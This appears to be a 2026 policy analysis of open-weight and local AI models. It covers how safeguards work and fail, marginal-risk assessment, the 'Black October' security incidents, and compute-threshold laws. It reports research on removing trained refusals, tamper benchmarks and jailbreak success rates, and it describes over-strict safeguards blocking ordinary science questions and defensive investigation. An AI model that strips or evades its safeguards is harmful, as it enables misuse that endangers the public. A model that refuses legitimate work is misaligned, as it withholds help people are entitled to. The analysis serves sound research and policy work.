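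Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. When a model runs locally, its developer has no account to ban. Good local models also weaken bans on closed services, because banned users can switch to them.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check a request before the main model answers it or the answer before the user sees it. Fasano and colleagues tried several simple techniques for getting past safeguards in simulated tests. Each technique worked on GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, and none worked on Claude with its safeguards switched on.

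Strict safeguards also block harmless work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over whenever Claude Fable 5 refused a question. Together they scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of ordinary science questions. The score fell to 56% when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, so the safeguards had blocked more than a third of the questions.

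A developer can publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filter, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. A business that wants to avoid trouble may well use the filter anyway.

Identity checks let a developer offer a dangerous ability only to approved users. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai said it would give GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. Z.ai can enforce that rule on its own service, but anyone it turns away can download the weights.

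A developer that hosts its own model can correct a mistake for every user at once. In April 2025, outside testers found that a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120B, which Casper and colleagues say people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but people would have to choose to install it. Most people want security fixes for ordinary software, but someone who values a model's dangerous abilities has good reason to keep the old copy.

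As a last resort, a developer can withdraw a model that it hosts. In June 2026, Nolan reported in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that a US Commerce Department order had forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide. A government can order a website to stop offering an open-weight model, but the order doesn't affect the copies people already have.

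Researchers have developed some ways to trace open-weight models after release. A developer can hide a watermark in the weights, and statistical tests can show whether one published model descends from another. These methods help enforce licences and study how models spread, but they don't show what anyone does with a copy that stays on a private machine.

### What a commercial host can still see

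Some of this control survives when an open-weight model is too large for its user's computer and runs on a hosting company's machines instead. AISI says that nobody can apply monitoring, filters and bans universally once the weights are public. A hosting company can still apply them to its own customers, though how much it can do depends on whether it runs the model itself or only rents out the machine.

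| Safeguard | Host runs the model for customers | Customer runs a copy on a rented server | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Host can read requests | Host sees payments and computing use, but usually not the text | Nobody sees anything |
| Filters | Host can add its own | Customer decides | User decides |
| Bans and identity checks | Host can refuse or remove a customer | Host can refuse or remove a customer | No account exists |
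| Updates and withdrawal | Host can replace or drop the model | Host can end the rental, but the customer may have another copy | User decides |

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 belong in the third column because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, rather than using Z.ai's service or another provider's. It warns that the same tests on those services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

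The table shows what hosts could do, but there is little public evidence of how much they check. Developers also require little of them. *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on that model's licence terms, explains that only the very largest cloud companies need Z.ai's permission to use the model, and that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash doesn't have that condition. A customer banned by one host can also try another.

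Still, a host knows who is paying, and police or regulators can question it. This oversight is temporary for any given level of general ability, because models small enough to run without a host reach that level within months.

### Refusals trained into the model

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding it for declining. The weights then store this tendency to refuse, so every copy has it. But the training changes how the model responds much more than what it knows, so the hazardous knowledge remains in the weights.

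A model's refusals have gaps even when nobody has tampered with them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated bad intent. A developer can't easily close this gap, because security professionals write exploits too, and the model can't check who is asking.

Anyone with the weights can remove refusals cheaply. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that Anthropic did so to GLM-5.3 for about $4,400 in computing, with little loss of ability. Most people wouldn't have to do it themselves, because others have already altered thousands of open-weight text models this way, according to Casper and colleagues. Refusals on a local model therefore mainly stop people who make a harmful request on impulse or don't know that altered versions exist.

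### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

If refusals fail because the knowledge is still in the weights, developers can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed.

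Their filter worked in two stages. A program searched every document for a list of suspicious terms, which cleared more than 90% of the documents with almost no computation. A small AI model then classified the rest as documents to keep or drop. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

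The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of related scientific text, adjusting the weights 10,000 times. The filtered models still resisted relearning it, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the main training.

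The ten thousand steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $85 to $140 at the rental prices that Air and colleagues give for two slightly older chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They think the bigger obstacle would be obtaining good training text. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its creators more than $200,000, and it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for truly dangerous material.

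Filtering also can't stop a model from using hazardous text that a user or a search tool puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both supplied text and further training.

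A model adds little for an expert who can find and read the right paper, but more for a novice who may not understand the paper or know which one to look for. The model might also fail to identify the right paper. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that nobody has directly tested whether the same holds for large models. If it does, filtering would remain useful even on a computer with internet access.

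It is also unclear how well the method would work on the best local models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, while leading models are trained on trillions, and their models were weaker than others of the same size. A larger model might learn the same knowledge from fewer of the documents that the filter missed. Casper and colleagues also cite a finding by Wallace and colleagues that the filtering OpenAI had used for gpt-oss was ineffective.

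Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, such as much of the knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter because defenders need it too. Filtering is nearly useless against fraud, because a developer cannot remove the ability to write a persuasive email and still have a useful model. One developer's filtering also achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model without it, because attackers will choose the capable model with the weakest safeguards.

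### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also leave the knowledge in place and try to make the safeguards hard to undo. Some methods simulate attacks during training, so that the model learns to keep refusing after someone has modified it. Their inventors often report that the safeguards withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But when other researchers test these defences, even the best ones last only several hundred steps of retraining, according to Casper and colleagues.

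*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared these defences on equal terms. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had the defences. It scored each modified model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests, and excluded results where the model's score on a general test had fallen by more than a tenth. Tampering could push every model above 0.74. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size offers no protection in the range that runs on home computers.

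Only one defence lowered the worst score noticeably, by 0.12, and it also made the model much less capable. Before anyone had tampered with it, the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended version, so few people would choose to use it.

None of the defences Hossain and colleagues tried withstood full-strength tampering, but they did better against a deliberately weakened version, where one of them cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That protection may still be useful, because some damage to safeguards is accidental. They found that even retraining on harmless text made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, so a company could weaken its model's refusals just by adapting it to its own documents. They did not test models with filtered training data, so their results don't contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues.

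### Testing and staged release

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so it has to find problems before release. The usual tests aren't enough because they examine the model as the developer trained it, not as an attacker might modify it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place and describes the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing the effects of harmful retraining before release.

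Even a thorough test can't show what people will later get out of the same weights, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 illustrated. Outsiders with enough skill and money could train any published model further, whereas the developer of a closed model can retest it whenever methods improve and add restrictions if needed.

Releasing a model in stages gives its developer some time to learn from real use while it still has control. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400. An analyst told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese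 lab had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons before.

The delay set a useful precedent but probably did little to prevent misuse. Two weeks is a short time to repair software, and Anthropic's September results suggest that the safeguards remained easy to get past, whatever Z.ai did to strengthen them. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

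A developer could keep control for longer by releasing only part of a model. In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the layers and the developer's server runs the others, so the developer can still cut off access. But the two machines have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Encryption can also let a computer run a model without being able to read it, but this currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Qwen3.8-27B. Casper and colleagues treat these methods as possible steps towards an open release, not substitutes for one, because the user can't run the whole model independently.

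### Privacy, independence and research

Legitimate users also gain privacy and independence when providers lose control of a model. AISI notes that a provider can't change or discontinue an open-weight model that people already use, and the order that shut down Claude Fable 5 in June showed why this matters to businesses. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) advises companies to check whether they could fall back on a self-hosted open-weight model, even a weaker one, for essential work.

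Provider safeguards can also block defensive work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use advanced closed models to investigate, but their safeguards blocked the work as a possible attack, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. That model is too large for a home computer, but smaller ones can also run without a provider's safeguards. By Qwen's own figures, Qwen3.8-27B comes close to Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, so a chemist blocked by Claude Fable 5's safeguards loses little by asking a local model.

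Researchers also need access to weights. O'Brien and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues, could not have done their experiments through a chat interface. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights and argued that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

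Research so far supports arguments both for and against releasing model weights. Open weights have let independent researchers discover which safeguards fail, but fixing a safeguard in the next model doesn't fix the copies of the last one that people already have. Much of this research can also be done without releasing the most capable models publicly. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak by current standards, and a developer could share stronger ones with vetted researchers, though it would then decide who could scrutinize its models.

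Privacy and independence are harder to separate from the risk, because they also depend on the developer having no access to the user's computer. If Anthropic could see a biological weapons project on someone's laptop, it could also read the medical and legal files people keep on theirs. If a developer could remotely switch off a dangerous local model, a government could order it to switch off other users' models as well.

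## How much risk local models add to what is already available

Losing control of a model matters only if people can then do harm they couldn't have done anyway. A fraudster without a local model can still use a closed one, rent a server for a larger open-weight one or write scam emails by hand. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond such alternatives. Sceptics have good reasons to think local models add little, though their case is fairly strong for hacking so far and very weak for fake sexual images.

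### Six steps, applied to phishing

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk. The paper applies them to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six. One of the six, a 2023 study of spear-phishing (sending deceptive emails tailored to a particular victim), left out existing defences, evidence of added risk and any statement of its uncertainty.

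The steps work as follows for a fraudster who runs a 30-billion-parameter model on a gaming card.

1. Identify the threat. The fraudster works alone, poses as a company's director and wants an employee to pay a false invoice.
2. Establish the existing risk. The Ubiquiti fraud worked without any language model, and fraudsters can now get convincing emails from closed ones.
3. List the existing defences. Email filters can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, and a company can require a second employee to approve large payments.
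4. Look for evidence of added risk. A local model could probably replace a closed one for this task, but neither the persuasion experiments nor Puri's simulation measured whether the switch would produce more victims.
5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. Filters examine the message and payment checks examine the transfer, so both work just as well when the model is local.
6. State the assumptions. The main one is that writing emails isn't what currently limits the amount of fraud.

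The last step matters most, because total losses depend on several quantities:

losses = number of fraudsters × emails each sends × share that succeed × average loss

A local model probably has little effect on the third and fourth. It could raise the first two, because its users can't be banned and pay no fee per email. If local models brought in ten new fraudsters for every existing one, and each did a tenth as much damage, losses would double even if no email became more convincing. But a closed model often can't distinguish a request for a phishing email from a request for ordinary business correspondence, so closed services may not be deterring many fraudsters now.

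Kapoor and colleagues assessed two threats and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this and a closed service can't easily tell an attacker's search from a defender's. That conclusion assumes that defenders keep better access than attackers to the best tools. It also doesn't cover exploiting flaws, which models have since become much better at.

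They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, even though Photoshop and simpler AI tools already existed and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. People can train an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the trained model, others need little skill to use it. Closed services can block requests for such images. Many of the open models involved were already small enough to run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

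The framework is weaker when releases come every few weeks because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, small increments accumulate. If each model adds 5% to the risk, the risk doubles after 15 releases, but assessors who compare each model only with the one before it see no alarming increase. They can avoid this by also comparing every release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023.

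### Attackers can rent a better model

An attacker with money can rent data-centre chips instead of running a model at home. The price of a new RTX 5090 in late 2026, at least $6,900, would pay for about 1,700 to 2,800 hours on an H100 at the rates Air and colleagues give. Eight H100s, which rent for $20 to $32 an hour in total, have enough memory for GLM-5.3, which is too large for any gaming card. A serious hacking group would therefore gain little from a model that fits on a desktop.

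Governments seem to be planning for attackers who have such access. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) reads the warning as an admission that nobody can now keep these abilities from malicious users.

Attackers can sometimes misuse closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's customisation service for less than $0.20. However, that model is several years old, and a developer can block such a method once it learns of it. In 2026, none of the techniques Fasano and colleagues tried got past Claude's safeguards.

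Hosts keep payment records and can turn customers away, so home hardware matters most to those who can't or won't use one. The obvious examples are offenders who make child sexual abuse images and self-replicating AI agents that can't pass identity checks.

The substitution argument compares local models with large open-weight models on lightly supervised servers, so it doesn't show that open-weight models in general add little risk. It also depends on those hosted models staying available. If governments made every hosting company check its customers, more attackers would turn to local models, and the marginal risk of local models would rise even if their capabilities stayed the same.

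Gomes expects restrictions to push users to offshore providers and unmonitored machines unless people also get supervised alternatives. Some of the evidence comes from chip export controls, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The smuggling shows how far some buyers will go to get around a hardware restriction, but not how many people would leave a monitored AI service for a laptop.

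### What an attacker needs besides a model

Most serious crimes need more than information or code. A biological attack requires materials and laboratory skill, and the trial with novices suggests that such skill is hard to get from a model. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that language models gave no significant help beyond the internet alone in getting the information needed for such an attack. Those studies tested much weaker models, but an attack still requires materials and practical skill.

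Hackers have to reach their victims and then make money from them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. The security company Hacktron says in *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* that stolen source code and customer data are hard to sell, whereas cryptocurrency and access to paid AI services are easy to turn into money. Criminals also risk prison, whichever model they use.

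These obstacles help more if they limit the total amount of crime than if they only lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a fraud gang can launder only $100,000 a month and already steals that much, a model that writes ten times as many emails adds almost nothing until the gang finds more accounts to move the money through.

A biological attack is different, because its steps multiply:

chance of success = chance of a workable plan × chance of getting materials × chance of completing the laboratory work

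Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plan has a 50% chance of working and the other two steps have chances of 10% and 2%. The total chance of success is then 0.1%. A model that made the plan certain to work would double the total to 0.2%, though the other steps would still keep it low. For an attack that could start a pandemic, doubling a very small chance may matter more than a large rise in fraud. The sceptics' argument therefore better supports the claim that such attacks remain unlikely than the claim that models add nothing to the danger. The trial of novices suggests that the added help was small in mid-2025, but its range of uncertainty included a doubling.

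### Yesterday's ability against today's defences

Local models gain an ability months after closed ones do, and in the meantime defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws that attackers could exploit. By the time an attacker can run an equally good model at home, many of the easily exploited flaws should be fixed.

The companies behind the July 2026 letter went further and argued that open weights themselves help defenders. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces their campaign to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories on July 24, PPC Land counted 77 three days later, and more than 270 companies and organisations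 had signed by August 3, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But its signatories argue that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers use advanced AI. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* supports this view by citing the defensive work an open-weight model did after the Hugging Face break-in.

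Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* suggests that NVIDIA benefits when many companies train and run models and no company is strong enough to develop its own chips. The signatories' argument may still be right, but the number of signatures is weak evidence for it.

Dario Amodei also opposed a ban in a reply published by Anthropic. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect his company from competition, but that those businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He called instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

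He disagreed with the letter mainly over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a delay of a few months before such models run at home helps defenders very little. The signatories' argument is stronger for software, because a company can send a fix to millions of machines within days.

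A fix still helps only where people install it. In October 2026, researchers disclosed PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had some exposure. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73% of PHP installations online ran unsupported versions.

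Home users can be even slower to install fixes. Attackers began exploiting flaws in Plex, a program for streaming films from a home computer, more than two months after a fix became available, and used them to install software that mines cryptocurrency. An attacker with last year's tools can therefore still find plenty of out-of-date software. In June, Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

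### No catastrophe so far

Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to a local model. In 2025, a simple explanation was that the models weren't good enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* describes tests, published that July by the security company Forescout, in which all 16 open-source models did poorly at finding and exploiting flaws. On underground forums, experienced criminals doubted that AI was much use for such work, and the enthusiasm came mostly from beginners.

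GLM-5.3 made that explanation less convincing. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued against alarm since April 2026. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he admitted that hacking was a harder case than earlier, more hypothetical fears about AI and biology. In the autumn he went further, writing that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview. He expected hacking incidents to accelerate, but he did not expect a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

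Five serious security problems then became public between October 16 and 23, and people began to call the month "Black October". Besides PHP2Shell and the Plex flaws, they included flaws in Brotli, a widely used compression program, and in GitLab, where many companies store their code. The fifth was weak keys at eMudhra, which issued certificates used to verify the identity of websites.

On October 30, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and that he wasn't a security expert. He now thinks "fine" understates an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it maintains software. He thinks the chaos has so far mostly affected people who run large digital products and hasn't brought down public infrastructure. His company, Interconnects AI, had signed the July letter, so his reconsideration goes somewhat against his earlier public position.

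### Whether open-weight models caused "Black October"

No public evidence shows that local models were used to find the PHP flaws. Security researchers found the flaws, and where it is known which models they used, none were downloaded open-weight models. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the company Calif used OpenAI's frontier models, while Google's security company Wiz used models developed in-house. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* cautions that the disclosure of a flaw doesn't mean anyone has exploited it, so the month's long list of flaws partly reflects defenders' work.

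Attackers did exploit some of the flaws. In one campaign they took full control of 24 firewalls in four countries, including two belonging to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Hacktron reports that the security company Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws on October 17, four days before their disclosure, and doesn't know how the attacker learned the details. There were no public reports that anyone had exploited the eMudhra keys or the GitLab flaw disclosed on October 21.

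One experiment suggests that an open-weight model would have struggled to do the hardest part alone. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for PHP2Shell and asked each to adapt it to a different server.

| Model | Type | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Failed, but worked on a local copy | Over 20 h | $26 |
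| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | Failed at the first step | Over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | Failed at the first step | Over 18 h | $120 |

The table reports one result per model, on one target, and a skilled hacker could have guided GLM-5.3 past the point where it got stuck. Hacktron also works with OpenAI, whose model did well. The gap between open-weight and closed models is smaller for finding flaws. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini had eight models search a small web application for flaws that its maintainers had since fixed. The open-weight models trailed the best closed ones only narrowly.

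Hacktron suspects that PHP2Shell didn't lead to the mass break-ins many people expected partly because the exploit was difficult to adapt. If so, the sceptics can't rely on the lack of break-ins for long, because that difficulty is shrinking. The open-weight models in the experiment are also too large to run on a gaming card, so the results make a leading role for a local model in October even less likely.

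The record is also incomplete. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Information Age (*Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*) that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. Even then, investigators may find the attacker's code without learning which model helped to write it. If they recognised a local model's role in one in ten of the attacks that used one, there would be a 35% chance that they had traced none after ten such attacks, and it would take about 30 attacks to bring that chance below 5%.

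This reasoning applies much less to catastrophes. People would notice a pandemic or a long national power cut even if no one could identify the model behind it. The lack of such an event is therefore good evidence that local models haven't yet caused one. It is weak evidence about ordinary crime, and it doesn't show what local models could do if they gained new abilities.

### Which arguments hold for which hazard

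| Sceptical argument | Strongest for | Weakest for | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has shown an added risk | Phishing | Fake sexual images | More victims when fraudsters switch from their next-best tool to a local model |
| Attackers can rent a better model | Organised hacking groups | Abuse imagery, self-replicating AI | Seized computers showing that serious attackers chose local models to avoid hosts |
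| Other obstacles remain | Biological weapons, large-scale fraud | Fake sexual images | A trial in which a local model greatly raises novices' success in the laboratory |
| Defences have moved on | Well-maintained software | Biology, unpatched devices | Local models regularly breaking into fully patched, monitored networks |
| No catastrophe has happened | Models released so far | Small crimes, future models | A major attack that investigators trace to a local model |

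All five arguments are weak when applied to fake sexual images. The models already run at home, their users have good reason to avoid monitored services, making an image requires no further resources, and there are documented victims. For biological weapons, the sceptics' case depends almost entirely on how hard it is to do the laboratory work and obtain the materials, because defences are slow and the absence of past incidents is weak evidence about rare events.

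Phishing would be the cheapest hazard to test. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails as training, so researchers could randomly assign employees to receive ones written by a local model, a closed model or a person, and compare how often each kind succeeds. To learn whether local models also lead more people to commit fraud, police would have to record which models they find on the computers they seize.

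## Why laws based on training compute miss small models

Laws on advanced AI mostly decide which models to cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Local models generally fall below the thresholds that trigger safety duties. Training a typical model with 30 billion parameters takes about two-thirds of the European Union's threshold and about a fifteenth of the one set by California and New York. A threshold low enough to cover every model of that size would also cover models small enough to run on a phone.

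### What the thresholds trigger

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model or its developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the first one at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data, according to *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer by the AI company Cohere. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. As of December 2026, the main thresholds are in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

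| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10²³ | Documentation, summary of training data, copyright policy | Exempt from documentation if free and openly licensed |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | No exemption |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish transparency reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | No exemption |
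| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Largely the same as California | No exemption |

The EU presumes that a model above its upper threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer can contest this with evidence but must keep meeting its duties during the review, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines and order recalls.

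The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the Californian duties in the table. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, update it every year and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York adopted the same revenue test in March 2026. It also cut its maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

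California defines a frontier model by its generality and training compute, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The definition applies whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The California Legislature knew that the law left smaller models out. It wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models "developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier" might pose catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need more legislation.

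### The sum for a 30-billion-parameter model

In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for estimating the compute of an ordinary dense model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model uses about two to make its prediction, and the training software uses about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

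Training a dense model with 30 billion parameters on the same amount of text takes 6.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Only the active parameters count toward the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model, so Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion of them, takes a tenth as much.

| Model, trained on 36 trillion tokens | Training compute | Share of the EU's upper threshold | Share of the US states' threshold |
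|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| 27 billion, dense | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | 5.8% |
| 30 billion, dense | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 65% | 6.5% |
| 40 billion, dense | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 86% | 8.6% |

Epoch AI thinks the largest dense model that will fit on a 32 GB gaming card has about 40 billion parameters. A dense model of that size or smaller, trained on 36 trillion tokens, would stay under the EU's upper threshold. The number of tokens is an assumption, and developers of newer models may use more. The 30-billion-parameter model would cross the EU's upper threshold at 56 trillion tokens and the American threshold at 556 trillion. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) cites an estimate that the world's entire stock of text for training is about 300 trillion tokens.

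All four models in the table exceed the EU's lower threshold. Their developers must therefore publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, but the Act's thresholds don't require them to find out whether the model can write exploits.

The upper threshold can also miss models far too large for a home computer. A mixture-of-experts model trained on 36 trillion tokens stays below it if it has fewer than 46 billion active parameters, however many it has in total.

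### Whether a teacher's compute counts

These calculations count only the compute used to train the small model itself. Many local models get part of their ability from a much larger model, as Muse Glimmer learned from Muse Spark. The results would change if the law counted the larger model's compute too.

The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation when they calculate a new model's training compute. They must still count the compute the parent uses to generate private training data, including answers the developer throws away. If the parent generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

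How much this adds depends on the kind of distillation. Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter of the teacher. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters that writes a trillion tokens of answers would add 2 × 10²³ operations, or 3% of the total for the dense 30-billion-parameter model. Learning from the teacher's scores for every possible next token can take much more computation, because the teacher has to process all of the student's training text. If the same teacher processed all 36 trillion tokens, it would add 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, bringing the total to 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold.

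The Commission's guidelines don't name this second method, but they tell developers to generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. Some distilled local models may therefore have to meet the EU's stricter duties. That depends on developers calculating this total and reporting it honestly. A company that distils a rival's closed model can't calculate it accurately, because it doesn't know how many parameters the rival's model has.

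Two other rules in the guidelines can give small models with the same abilities very different compute totals. The first excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data if that data is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A developer close to the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. The second rule counts a large model's training compute in full when a developer cuts that model down and reuses its weights to make a small one.

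The EU's lower tier at least requires developers to disclose some of this ancestry. They must say whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and name those models, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

The first version of New York's law treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the larger one had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing. Distillation included training a smaller model "with similar capabilities" on the larger one's output, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. If Muse Spark was expensive enough, the clause might have covered Muse Glimmer, though Meta could have argued that the two models' abilities weren't similar. The March 2026 amendment removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New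 York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's definition adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, but doesn't mention distillation.

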